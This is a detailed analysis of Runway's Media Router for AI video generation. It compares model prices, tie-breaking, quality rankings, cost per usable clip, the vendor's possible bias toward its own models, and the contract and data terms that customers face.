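It is also unclear whether the wording of the prompt affects the choice. The prompt's length does, because the router removes models that can't accept long prompts. Microsoft's router for text estimates how difficult each request is, but Runway describes nothing like that. gen-ai.news' *Evaluating Cost vs. Quality Using Runway Model Router* (2026), a short summary of a test that Runway published in September, describes a router that can move up to more capable models "when the prompt demands it". This is weak evidence that wording matters, because the phrase is second-hand and could be a loose description of the filters. If the wording has no effect, the mug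 and the dancers always go to the same model under the same configuration.

Runway doesn't explain how the router breaks ties. For example, WAN 3.0 and MiniMax's H3 Max both cost five credits per second at 480p. If a customer allowed only those two models and prioritized low cost, a five-second clip would cost 25 credits with either one. The router might then choose the faster model, whichever comes first in a list, or the better model, which would give the customer higher quality at no extra cost.

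Customers can answer some of these questions themselves, because dry runs are free:

- To find out whether wording matters, a developer can test a few hundred different prompts while keeping everything else the same. If the router picks the same model every time, wording probably has no effect on that kind of request.
- To see which models are eligible, a developer can set the cap so low that nothing passes. The error should then list the models that survived all the earlier filters.
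- To recover the ranking, a developer can add each chosen model to the deny list and run the test again until no models are left.

The catalogue has 27 video models, so that last experiment would take fewer than 30 dry runs for one type of request. It would show the order of the models but not the reasons for it, and a customer would have to repeat it as the catalogue changed.

Dry runs can't show what happens when a supplier's service fails. The busy-period option covers the customer's own limits, not failures at suppliers such as Google or ByteDance. Runway's sample code only prints an error message if a video fails, and the documentation doesn't mention automatically retrying with another model. If the router's ranking doesn't account for the failure, it will choose the same model when the request is sent again. Developers who can't tolerate an interruption should therefore have a second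 configuration ready that excludes the model the first one usually chooses.

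## What the cost setting selects at autumn 2026 prices

According to Runway's *API Pricing & Costs*, customers pay the standard rate of whichever model Media Router selects. Runway lists no extra charge for routing, so a clip costs the same as if the developer had requested that model by name.

The rates below are from the 23 November 2026 price list unless another date appears. Some customers may pay less. For example, Runway offered enterprises two months of free usage if they signed by 31 October.

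The cost setting probably always picks the cheapest eligible model. The launch announcement left some doubt about this, but Runway's API schema describes the cost ranking as "sorted by estimated credits". The description appears in the schema for the router's decision history, which customers can retrieve.

### Five seconds of video at 720p

Suppose a shop wants five seconds of 720p video from one widescreen product photo, and doesn't need sound. Five of the models that accept this request would cost:

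| Model | Maker | Calculation | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | xAI | 5 seconds × 3, plus 1 for the photo | 16 |
| Gen-4 Turbo | Runway | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 | Google | 5 × 7, plus 1 for the photo | 36 |
| Gen-4.5 | Runway | 5 × 12 | 60 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 5 × 30 | 150 |

The cost setting should select Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite, at 16 cents, because Runway lists nothing cheaper for this request. Seedance 2.5 costs more than nine times as much.

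The router should remove Google's Veo 3.1 from a five-second request before it compares prices, because in August Runway accepted only four, six or eight seconds for this model. Veo 3.1 costs 40 credits per second with sound, so five seconds would cost 200 credits and put it at the bottom of the table. The closest available lengths were four seconds for 160 credits and six seconds for 240.

If the photo were square and the shop asked for 16:9, the router might exclude the Lite model, because it copies the photo's shape, and choose Gen-4 Turbo instead, at 25 credits.

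The price can also rise when the shop is busy. Suppose its account can run five clips at a time on each model (an invented limit), and it requests 15 at once with the busy-period option on. The first five clips go to the Lite model, the next five to Gen-4 Turbo and the last five to Gemini Omni Flash 1.2, for a total of 385 credits. With the option off, all 15 would go to the Lite model for 240 credits, but ten would have to wait.

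### Resolution, length and sound

A higher resolution can change the router's choice as well as the price. For the same five seconds from one photo, the cheapest models are:

| Resolution | Cheapest model | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| 480p | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | 11 |
| 720p | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | 16 |
| 1080p | Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 | 51 |
| 4K | Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 | 106 |

The Lite model can deliver 1080p, but this costs 71 credits, and Runway says the model renders the clip at 720p and then enlarges it.

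These differences make it risky to leave the resolution out. 100,000 clips would cost $11,000 if the router defaults to 480p and $51,000 if it defaults to 1080p. A developer can't infer the router's default from the models' own defaults, because those differ. Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 defaults to 720p, and Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro to 1080p when it works from text. A developer can find the router's default with a dry run.

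Length can matter even more. The Lite model makes clips of up to 15 seconds, and a 15-second clip at 720p costs 46 credits. A 16-second clip needs a different model. The cheapest is Kling 4.0 Flash, which makes clips of up to 20 seconds and costs 151 credits for 16 seconds, more than three times the price of the 15-second Lite clip. Two eight-second clips from the Lite model would cost only 50 credits, but there would be a cut in the middle.

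Video with sound is harder to price, because Runway doesn't mention sound in the description of the Lite model. Runway's own video models don't produce sound through the API, according to a guide from Apiframe. Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 probably produces sound, as version 1.1 did, and would cost 36 credits. The cheapest model that certainly includes sound at exactly 720p is Kling 4.0 Flash, at 47 credits.

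Adding the sound separately may be cheaper. ElevenLabs' sound-effects model costs one credit per second, so a clip from the Lite model with five seconds of effects costs 21 credits. However, the effects model works only from a text description, so someone would have to match sounds such as footsteps or a closing door to the picture.

### When a price cap changes the result

With the cost setting, a price cap usually can't change which model the router picks. If the cheapest model is above the cap, so are all the others, and the request fails.

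The cap has more effect in busy periods. If the shop with 15 clips had set a cap of 30 credits, Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 would not have been eligible. The last five clips would have waited for the Lite model, and the bill would have been 285 credits instead of 385.

With the quality setting, a cap can change the choice even if the customer doesn't edit anything. For example, Kling 4.0's list price at 720p is 15.7 credits per second, so five seconds comes to 78.5 credits, which Runway rounds up to 79. Until 30 November, Runway took 20% off the 79 credits and rounded up again, which made the price 64.

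A cap of 70 credits therefore allowed Kling 4.0 in November but excluded it from 1 December, unless Runway extended the discount. A customer with that cap who received only Kling 4.0 clips on Monday 30 November could have received clips from another model the next day.

An allow list can turn the price change into a failure. Suppose the list contains only Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5, and the cap is 70 credits:

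| Model | Price in November | Price from 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 4.0 | 64 | 79 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Result | Kling 4.0 makes the clip | No eligible model |

The customer could fix this by raising the cap to 79 credits or by adding Gen-4.5, which costs 60. Cutting the clip to four seconds would also work, because Kling 4.0 would then cost 63 at the list price.

A customer who depends on one model should set the cap somewhat above its list price, even during a promotion. Like Kling 4.0, ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 speech model had a temporary price. Runway charged 2.2 credits per 1,000 characters for it until 12 October, then 5.

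### How much a customer saves

The savings depend on which model the customer was using before. At 100,000 of the shop's clips, the cost setting would bring the bill down to $16,000:

| Previous model | Previous bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| Gen-4 Turbo | $25,000 | $9,000 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | $16,000 | $0 |

The $44,000 saving comes from using a cheaper model, and a customer could get all of it without a router by reading the price list and requesting the Lite model by name. The figures are also based on every clip being usable. A customer who needed four attempts with the Lite model to get one good clip would spend 64 credits, more than the price of one clip from Gen-4.5.

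The router adds the ability to switch models when prices or the catalogue change. For example, five seconds of 720p video from one photo costs 51 credits with Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and 36 with version 1.2. Runway added version 1.2 on 5 November, according to *Runway API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' release notes. Moving from version 1.1 to 1.2 would save a customer $15,000 on 100,000 clips.

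The router would make that switch automatically only for customers with a deny list that rules out the cheaper models but not Google's new one. If a company had an allow list of Google's models, the router would keep using version 1.1 until someone added 1.2 to the list. If a company had no list, the new version would make no difference at 720p, because the Lite model was already cheaper.

At 1080p, Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 lowered the minimum price even for a customer with no list. Before 5 November, the cheapest silent clip cost 60 credits, from Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro or Kling 3.0 Pro. The new version cost 51 credits, a saving of $9,000 on 100,000 clips.

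A similar change had happened at 720p on 1 October, when Runway added the Lite model. If Gen-4 Turbo's price was the same then as in November, it was the cheapest option for the shop's request until that day. The cost setting would then have switched the shop's requests from Runway's own model to xAI's, saving nine credits a clip.

Prices of existing models can also fall. Runway launched Seedance 2.0 Mini in June at 16 credits per second. By late November it cost 15 credits per second at 720p and 7 at 480p, so the price of a five-second clip at 480p had fallen from 80 credits to 35.

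The value of automatic switching depends on how many clips the customer makes and how long the customer would take to notice a better price. Using Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 for a month too long would cost $15,000 for a company that makes 100,000 clips a month, and $150 for one that makes 1,000. The smaller company might reasonably ignore the router and check the price list a few times a year.

### A short speech example

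For very short recordings, minimum charges can make models with different rates cost the same. A sample speech request from Runway has a 57-character script. Eleven v4 costs 5 credits per 1,000 characters, and Eleven v4 Turbo, which Runway added on 10 November, costs 3. The script would cost a fraction of a credit at either rate, but both models have a one-credit minimum, so both cost one credit. ByteDance's Seed Audio 1.0 has a five-credit minimum.

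The prices differ for a 2,000-character script, which costs 6 credits with Eleven v4 Turbo, 10 with Eleven v4 and 40 with the older Eleven v3. A customer who tests the cost setting on one short sentence could therefore see the router choose a different model for longer scripts.

### Whether Runway adds a margin

The router compares the prices Runway charges, so it can find the cheapest model on Runway Dev but not the cheapest place to buy that model. Public prices elsewhere suggest that Runway charges the same as the maker for some models made by other companies and more for others.

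Runway appears to add no markup to the price of Veo 3.1. A developer's post on Google's forum, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient with what is...*, cites a price of $0.40 per second from Google's API documentation, which equals Runway's 40 credits. Another Google page seemed to the developer to give $0.40 as the price of a whole video, but a price per second is more plausible for a model that makes clips of different lengths.

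Runway may add a few percent to the price of Kling's models. Costbench's *Kling API vs Runway API Pricing* (2026) lists Kling's own API at 8.4 to 42 cents per second, while Runway charges 9 to 43 cents for Kling 3.0. If the ends of the two ranges refer to the same versions, Runway charges 7% more at the bottom and 2% more at the top. Costbench is not very reliable, though. It also concludes that Runway is 96% cheaper than Kling, apparently because it compared the price of one Runway credit with that of a second of Kling video.

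The gap looks larger for Seedance 2.5. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* estimates $1.227 per clip, which matches five seconds at 720p. Runway charges $1.50, or 22% more. Segmind is also a reseller, so its price isn't ByteDance's own, but it probably doesn't sell at a loss.

The difference may be wider at 480p. Segmind charges the same rate per token (here, a small unit of video) at both resolutions. A 480p frame has less than half as many pixels as a 720p frame. If the number of tokens falls in proportion, five seconds at 480p costs about 55 cents from Segmind and $1.00 from Runway.

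Runway may still make money on a model when the prices are equal, because it may buy at a discount. Cloudflare's *RunwayML Gen-4.5* lists Runway's own Gen-4.5 at $0.12 per second, the same price Runway charges, and Cloudflare presumably keeps part of that.

A customer who has already settled on Seedance 2.5 could save more by changing seller than by using the router. Segmind charges $27,300 less than Runway for 100,000 five-second clips at 720p. The customer would have to weigh that saving against the cost of another contract and security review, which Runway Dev is supposed to spare its customers.

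## The September 2026 test of cost against quality

On 24 September 2026 Runway published a test called *Evaluating Cost vs. Quality Using Runway Model Router*. The company ran 250 image-to-video prompts through different router configurations, then compared the cost per generation with the share of usable clips.

According to gen-ai.news, the configurations differed meaningfully on both measures, and none was best on both. The outlet took "usable" to mean good enough for real-world deployment, but its summary doesn't include an exact definition. The summary also doesn't include the names of the configurations or judges, or the cost or usable rate of any configuration.

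The one result in the summary means that the cheapest configuration didn't also have the highest usable rate, which is close to what anyone would expect. That would be true whether paying more raised the rate from 78% to 80% or from 40% to 80%, and a customer should respond very differently to those two results. With 250 clips per configuration, the margin of error on a usable rate is about five or six percentage points, so a test of this size could easily tell 40% from 80% but not 78% from 80%.

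The catalogue has also changed since the test. A week later, xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite probably replaced Runway's Gen-4 Turbo as the cost setting's choice for silent five-second clips at 720p. In May, Arena, a site where people vote between clips from unnamed models, ranked Gen-4 Turbo 50th in an image-to-video list that ended at 51. If Runway tested clips like these, its September result for the cost setting applies to a different model than the one a customer would get in December.

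### Paying for failed attempts

A customer who needs one good clip has to pay for the bad ones too. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of being usable, and one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. The customer always pays for a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p has to start again. The average number of attempts N is therefore 1 + (1 − p) × N, which works out to 1/p. So

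cost per usable clip = price ÷ p

The prices below are for five seconds at 720p from one photo. The usable shares are only examples.

| | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite | Gen-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | 16 credits | 60 credits |
| Usable share | 40% | 80% |
| Average attempts | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Cost per usable clip | 40 credits | 75 credits |
| The same, with a 50-credit review of every attempt | 165 credits | 137.5 credits |

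The Lite model costs less per usable clip here, even though fewer than half of its clips are usable. If 80% of Gen-4.5 clips are usable, the Lite model is cheaper as long as more than 21% of its clips are usable.

The last row adds 50 credits per clip for a person to watch it and decide whether to keep it. That is 50 cents, or one minute of work at $30 an hour. With review included, the Lite model costs (16 + 50) ÷ 0.4 = 165 credits per usable clip, and Gen-4.5 costs (60 + 50) ÷ 0.8 = 137.5. The two models cost the same per usable clip when a review costs 28 credits, or about 34 seconds of work.

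The cost setting would still pick the Lite model, because it compares only the prices of single generations. The price cap also applies only to single generations, so a cap of 20 credits doesn't stop a customer from spending 160 on ten failures. Waiting time also adds up across failed attempts. The Lite model needs twice as many attempts on average, so if the customer makes them one at a time, it would have to be twice as fast to deliver a usable clip equally soon.

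### Prompts that keep failing

The formula can underestimate the cost when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose half of a customer's prompts are easy for the Lite model, with 75% of attempts usable, and half are hard, with only 5% usable. The average is still 40%, so the formula gives 40 credits per usable clip. But an easy clip costs an average of 16 ÷ 0.75 = 21 credits, and a hard one 16 ÷ 0.05 = 320. A customer who keeps trying until every prompt works would pay an average of 171 credits per clip, more than four times the formula's figure.

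If Gen-4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on both kinds of prompt, it costs 75 credits per usable clip and is now much the better choice, even with free reviews. Trying the Lite model once and switching to Gen-4.5 after a failure would lower the average to 61 credits. The customer would have to build this cascade, since Runway doesn't describe a router that checks a finished clip and tries another model. The cascade also saves credits only if reviews are cheap. At 50 credits a review, it averages 148.5 credits, compared with 137.5 for going straight to Gen-4.5.

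Some requests do fail repeatedly. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reported in January that video generators still struggled with complex natural movement such as dance. Newer models may do better, but a studio that wants a dance video shouldn't assume that a sixth attempt will work after five have failed.

Testers can find such prompts by running each prompt several times and counting those that never produce a usable clip. gen-ai.news doesn't mention repeated attempts. If Runway generated only one clip per prompt, it couldn't tell a model that fails at random from one that always fails on the same prompts.

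### From votes to Elo scores

Most public rankings of video models are based on votes in which people see two clips and choose the better one. A vote counts the same whether both clips are good or both are useless, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a model's clips are fit to publish.

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how one independent company tests video models. For image-to-video, evaluators compare two clips made from the same starting image and prompt, without seeing the models' names. They can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. In the text-to-video tests, about one comparison in five is a check with an answer most people agree on, and the company discards all votes from a session that fails these checks.

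The company then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. It reports them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On the usual version of that scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Only the gaps matter, so a score from one leaderboard can't be compared with a score from another.

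Runway has used these scores in its own marketing, announcing on 1 December 2025 that Gen-4.5 was first in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking with 1,247 points (Runway, 2025). The Decoder reported that the nearest rivals were Google's Veo 3 with 1,226 and Kling 2.5 with 1,225. A lead of 21 points means people would prefer Gen-4.5 to Veo 3 about 53% of the time.

xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 later topped the ranking, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported. By May 2026, a list from the AI company Reka ranked Gen-4.5 eighth, at least 147 points behind Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. With a gap that large, people would prefer the HappyHorse clip at least 70% of the time.

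Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* gives late-October scores for image-to-video, the task in Runway's test. The table shows seven of the ranked models that Runway also sells, with the makers' own prices for 1080p.

| Model | Rank | Elo score | Maker's price per minute | Preferred to Kling 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 3 | 1,138 | $34.12 | 69% |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 4 | 1,132 | $9.12 | 68% |
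| WAN 3.0 | 5 | 1,127 | $12.00 | 68% |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 6 | 1,125 | $5.76 | 67% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 7 | 1,121 | $22.45 | 67% |
| Veo 3.1 | 13 | 1,028 | $24.00 | 54% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 18 | 1,000 | $10.08 | – |

The first four models are so close that any of them could be the best. Seedance 2.5 costs nearly six times as much as MiniMax H3 Max, and people would prefer it to H3 Max about 52% of the time. A quality setting that followed these scores and ignored price would still choose Seedance 2.5 over H3 Max. A customer could set a price cap here and lose almost no quality.

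Veo 3.1 shows that a high price doesn't guarantee a high rank. The ranking covers video with sound, so it can't be used to judge Runway's own models, which don't produce sound through the API. Google's Gemini Omni Flash led the October ranking for video without sound. Its successor, version 1.2, costs 36 credits on Runway for a five-second clip, compared with 60 for Gen-4.5.

Ranks also change quickly. Seedance 2.0 fell from first in August to seventh by late October on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. In mid-November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's votes, ranked Seedance 2.0 sixth for video and the newer Seedance 2.5 seventh, although Seedance 2.5 had the higher image-to-video score in October. Artificial Analysis and Arena use different voters and prompts, and IT之家 warns against comparing separate leaderboards. A router's quality ranking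 could go out of date within weeks, and Runway doesn't disclose what its ranking is based on or how often it changes.

Runway tells developers that if they allow new models, their routing "keeps improving" without changes to their code. That is plausible for the quality setting if Runway keeps its ranking up to date. Under the cost setting, the router switches to a new model because it is cheaper, whether or not its clips are better.

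### When the best average is the wrong choice

Suppose, for illustration, that one model gives usable clips for 90% of prompts about people and 50% of prompts with a legible product label, while for another the figures are 60% and 75%. With an equal mix of prompts, the first model has the better average, 70% against 67.5%. A drinks company that animates only bottles should still use the second model, but a router with a single quality score per model would choose the first.

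Real rankings show the same kind of reversal. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had HappyHorse-1.0 level with Seedance 2.0. Without sound, HappyHorse-1.0 was 84 points ahead, enough for people to prefer it 62% of the time. xAI's Grok Imagine was fourth without sound and eleventh with it. A customer who used the ranking with sound to choose a model for silent product clips could have overlooked a strong one.

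Artificial Analysis also ranks models by subject and skill once a category has enough votes. The company notes that one model may lead on human performance and lip sync while another leads on animation or on-screen text. These rankings would give a router more information than one overall score. However, experiments with commercial video models by Wang and by Tam and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt to a model brings only a small gain.

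Artificial Analysis writes difficult prompts because leading models all handle simple requests well. It also tests ten-second clips at 1080p where a model can make them. A shop that wants five seconds of a mug turning on a table may see much less difference between models than the scores show, and could be wasting money on the quality setting.

### Automated judges

Human votes are slow and expensive, so researchers have trained programs to score video. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *AIGV-Assessor*, collected 36,576 clips from 15 text-to-video models and reported that existing quality measures generally fell short on AI video. The measures had trouble with faults specific to generated clips, such as impossible objects and unnatural movement.

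The results of newer automatic judges still often differ from human judgments. In *VidRouteBench*, the automatic score differed from them in almost a third of comparisons. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, because Tam and colleagues' raters often disagreed with one another.

Errors by the judge don't affect all models equally. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the good clips and, by mistake, 30% of the bad ones:

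| | Lite model | Gen-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly usable | 40% | 80% |
| Accepted by the judge | 50% | 70% |
| True cost per usable clip | 40 credits | 75 credits |
| Cost according to the judge | 32 credits | 86 credits |

The cheap model produces more bad clips, so a judge that lets bad clips through raises its usable rate more. If Runway used an automated judge in September, the cheap configurations could have looked better than they were. Before relying on the usable rates, a customer would need to know how often that judge agreed with people.

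Human reviewers would raise a different problem, because each has their own standard for what is good enough. In an example from Wang, Duan and colleagues, 16 of 20 people rated one clip excellent and 15 rated another excellent, yet all 20 preferred the same clip when they compared the two directly. "Usable" is a judgement about a single clip, so two careful reviewers could report quite different rates for the same 250 clips.

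Written instructions can make reviewers more consistent. *T2VWorldBench* (2026), a set of tests for video models, includes instructions for scoring realism from 1 to 5 and lists what to look for, such as violations of physics. Someone still has to decide whether a 3 is usable, and it may be good enough for a social media post but not for a television advertisement. A commercial customer may also care about things a realism score misses. btw.media's *Runway’s hardest test is the video a creative team can accept* gives the example of a product shot that has to preserve the product. A shoe company can't use a clip that shows its shoe with the wrong number of eyelets, however beautiful the clip is.

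### A seller's test on one task

Runway ran the September test on its own product. It chose the prompts and configurations, and it had an interest in showing that the router worked well. That doesn't make the results false, and the reported finding that no configuration was best at everything is hardly self-promotional. The test covered only image-to-video, so it provides no evidence about images, audio, or video generated from text alone.

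At launch, Runway claimed that the router "automatically selects the best" model for every request. The September 2026 test supports a narrower claim, that some settings cost more and give more usable clips. It doesn't show that the router chose well for each prompt. To show that, Runway would have to test the same prompts on the models the router rejected.

Within each configuration, the router may have used the same model for every prompt, except when that model was busy. This would have happened if all 250 requests had the same length, resolution and type of input, and the wording of the prompt doesn't affect the choice. The test would then have compared a few video models, and a customer could get the same results by naming the winning model directly.

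*Auto Routing Benchmark*, by LiteLLM, which makes routing software for language models, compares the company's routers with a shuffled control. The control costs the same but ignores which requests suit which model. A router that does no better than the control saves money only by using cheaper models more often, with no skill in choosing which requests to send them.

LiteLLM tested two routers on three of Google's Gemini models. The one that routed requests by meaning cut costs by about 58%, got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right, and did significantly better than the shuffled control. The other, which used fixed rules about complexity, got 71 right at the same cost and did not beat the control. LiteLLM was also testing its own product, but it published an unfavorable result for one of its routers.

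As of early December 2026, nobody outside Runway seems to have published a test of Media Router. In May, Microsoft (2026) released a free tool for testing its text router. Developers can use it to measure quality, cost and speed on their own prompts, and to see what they lose by restricting the list of models. A tool like that would let customers repeat a seller's test under their own conditions, though someone would still have to judge the video.

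Runway's customers can do much of this themselves. A company could take 250 of its own photos and prompts, use dry runs to see which model each configuration picks, generate the clips, and have them reviewed by people who don't know which model made each one. One clip per prompt from the Lite model, Gen-4.5 and Seedance 2.5 would cost $565 at November prices, plus $375 for reviews at 50 cents each. Three attempts per prompt with each model, enough to start identifying prompts that keep failing, would bring the total to $2,820. For a company that makes 100,000 clips a year, the test would pay for itself if it saved three cents a clip.

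## Relying on a router owned by a company that sells models

When a customer sets Media Router to favour quality, Runway decides whether its own Gen-4.5 is better than the video models it resells from Google, ByteDance and others. Runway earns a different amount from each model, so it has a financial interest in that decision.

Runway may earn more when the router picks another company's model than when it picks one of Runway's own. Runway charges 60 cents for five seconds of Gen-4.5 at 720p and keeps whatever is left after computing costs. It charges $1.50 for the same length of Seedance 2.5, but has to pay a supplier. If it pays about what the reseller Segmind charges the public, it keeps about 27 cents. Gen-4.5 would then be more profitable only if it costs Runway less than 33 cents to run. Runway doesn't publish what it pays for Seedance or what Gen-4.5 costs to run, so the router could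 be biased towards expensive outside models as well as towards Runway's own.

Runway also has good reasons to route requests fairly. Most of the models in its catalogue come from other companies, and customers who suspect bias can name a model themselves. But the risk of losing customers only discourages bias that customers can notice.

### What self-preference would look like

Bias is easiest to detect under the cost setting, because prices are public. At November prices, the router should choose xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite over Runway's Gen-4 Turbo for a silent five-second clip at 720p. A customer who kept getting Gen-4 Turbo would know something was wrong.

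Runway could still favour its own model even if the router followed the ranking, because Runway sets the prices. If it raised the Lite model's rate from three credits per second to five, the clip would cost 26 credits, one more than with Gen-4 Turbo, and the router would correctly choose Runway's model. Customers could see the increase on the price list, but they would need xAI's own price to judge whether it was justified.

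To check the router's choices under the latency setting, a customer has to measure speed. Timing 20 five-second clips each from Gen-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 would cost $12.20. The results would vary with the time of day, and models that Runway runs itself may legitimately be faster. Runway also sets how many clips an account can generate at once on each model. With the busy-period option on, higher limits for Runway's own models would direct more of the overflow to them.

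Quality is the hardest to check. Runway doesn't disclose its ranking, and people often disagree about which of two clips is better. Suppose the router picks Gen-4.5 although people would prefer a rival's clip 55% of the time. With 100 side-by-side comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a 55% result could easily be chance. With 800, the margin is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect the preference. At November prices, 800 pairs of clips from Gen-4.5 and Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 would cost $768, not including pay for the people comparing them.

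A large bias would be easier to find. If the router ranked Gen-4.5 above models that beat it by 100 points or more in independent tests of the same task, Runway would need to explain why.

### What customers can check

Runway answers such doubts by pointing to what it calls transparency. Every response includes the model's name and cost, so customers can "verify the router is behaving the way you configured it". With this information and free dry runs, customers can check that the router followed their lists and cap, and that it chose the cheapest model when they asked for that. They can't check whether the "highest-quality" model deserved that ranking.

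Customers can also prevent any bias towards Runway's own models by putting those models on a deny list. The list would be short, because Runway makes only four of the video models and two of the image models on the platform. Customers would have to add to it whenever Runway released another model, and it wouldn't stop the router from favouring outside models with high margins.

In *Runway Dev*, its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, Runway tells buyers that every routing decision can be "read back and audited". This means customers can inspect their own records. No independent audit of the ranking appears to be public, and the listing has no customer reviews. Runway does have a SOC 2 Type II report, for which outside auditors examine a company's data security controls over a period of months, but that report is not evidence about how Runway ranks models.

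The contract could make it harder for a customer to audit the router. Runway's enterprise terms of 1 June 2026 class its software as confidential and forbid customers to reverse engineer the service (Runway, 2026). Ordinary dry runs should be allowed, since they are a documented feature. A customer who wants to reconstruct the whole ranking from hundreds of dry runs and publish it may need legal advice.

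The same terms give enterprise customers some protection, because Runway warrants that the service will work materially as its documentation describes. A cost setting that repeatedly chose more expensive models might breach that warranty. If Runway didn't fix the problem within 30 days, the customer could end the contract and get back prepaid fees for the remaining period. A claim about the quality setting would be much harder to prove, since Runway doesn't define "highest-quality".

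### When a new model takes over

When a new model becomes eligible automatically, the company whose model does the work can change, as well as the price. For a shop that used the cost setting with no lists, xAI's Lite model probably replaced Runway's Gen-4 Turbo for silent clips on 1 October.

The most visible change is in how the clips look, because two models can animate the same photo with different camera movement, lighting and detail. A shop halfway through making videos of its autumn range could end up with two sets that don't match.

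A new model may also refuse prompts that the old one accepted, because makers can apply their own content rules on top of Runway's. According to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, developers pay as much for a moderated generation as for a successful one. In May 2025, Runway still refunded the credits. At 16 credits a clip, a refusal rate of 5% would waste $800 on 100,000 requests.

Runway also suspends accounts that make too many moderated requests, and it doesn't specify whether refusals by outside model makers count toward a suspension. A dry run probably can't predict whether the chosen model will refuse a request, because the model doesn't generate anything during the dry run.

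The marks that identify a clip as AI-generated can change with the model too. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in video and images from its models, while some other companies attach a signed record to the file. A publisher whose software checks for only one kind of mark could miss clips that carry another. Runway doesn't describe a router setting that requires a particular mark.

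Finally, the customer's photos may go to a different company. Runway lists 22 outside companies that may process customers' personal data, depending on the features used. They include xAI, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, as well as hosts such as fal and Runware, which run models made by others. Runway sells MiniMax's models but doesn't list MiniMax, so one of the hosts may run them. Customers therefore can't always tell from a model's maker which company receives their data.

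### What an allow list prevents, and what it costs

An allow list stops the router from switching to new models, but it can still switch between the models on the list when a price changes or one of them is busy. A customer who wants the same model every time has to list only one for each type of output, and the router then does little that a direct request wouldn't.

The customer also gives up automatic access to cheaper and better models, and a short list can fail completely if Runway withdraws the models on it. The enterprise terms give some protection, because Runway promises not to remove material functions named in a customer's order while that order lasts. A company that depends on one model could ask to have it named there.

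Customers can recover much of what they give up with an allow list by keeping a second configuration, open to every model, that they use only for dry runs. When it picks a different model from the restricted configuration, the customer has a new model worth testing. If the clips look right and the lawyers approve the supplier, the customer adds the model to the allow list. The dry runs are free, so the customer loses only the time spent on the review.

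### Customers who may not use Chinese models

Some of the strongest video models on Runway Dev come from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Kling, Alibaba and MiniMax. Runway doesn't describe a way to filter the router's models by country, so a customer who wants to avoid these models has to exclude them by name.

An allow list is much safer than a deny list, which goes out of date quickly. Between 10 and 20 November, Runway added five models from ByteDance, Kling and MiniMax to its web app. If the models reached the developer platform at the same pace, a customer would have had to edit the deny list four times in eleven days.

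The list applies only to routed requests, and Runway's ready-made Recipes come with their models already selected. According to Runway's *Enterprise FAQ* (2026), its features may also use an outside model in their processing if the customer has enabled that model. If an administrator disables a model, Runway sends no data to that model's provider. A customer with a strict ban should ask whether this switch also covers Recipes and the API.

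Some customers care where their data goes. Runway wrote in the April FAQ that its providers for Seedance and Kling had confirmed they would not process customers' data in China. Its list of processors is consistent with this, placing Kling and ByteDance's BytePlus in Singapore. The FAQ gives no such assurance for MiniMax or Alibaba, though the list places Alibaba's cloud company in the United States.

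Where customer data is processed depends on the reseller as well as the model's maker. Foundry, which makes visual-effects software, lists ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud, Kling and MiniMax as processing data in China. Processing the data in Singapore instead would not help a customer whose rules forbid Chinese-owned suppliers.

Excluding Chinese models may reduce quality only slightly. In Artificial Analysis's October scores for image-to-video, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was six points behind the Chinese model Seedance 2.5, so people would prefer the Seedance clip about 51% of the time. The exclusion could matter more for long clips, because Kling 4.0 Flash, which is also Chinese, was the cheapest model for a 16-second clip in November.

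### Training, retention and security

Runway's promises about data depend on the customer's contract. The enterprise terms prohibit Runway from training its models on customers' content. The FAQ says every outside model provider has made the same commitment for both inputs and outputs.

Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), dated 11 May, covers the API and lets the company train on both inputs and outputs. Developers without an enterprise contract might not expect this, because Runway advertised "contractual commitments not to train on your data" in its Runway Dev announcement.

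| | Enterprise terms, June 2026 | Standard terms, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May Runway train on customers' content? | No | Yes |
| Does Runway defend customers against claims that its service infringes? | Yes | No such promise |
| Who is responsible for claims about outputs? | Generally the customer | The customer |
| General limit on Runway's liability | The previous 12 months' payments | The previous 12 months' payments or $100, with some exceptions |

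The standard terms may have changed since May. The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version captured on 8 October. Developers may also have accepted additional terms for a particular service.

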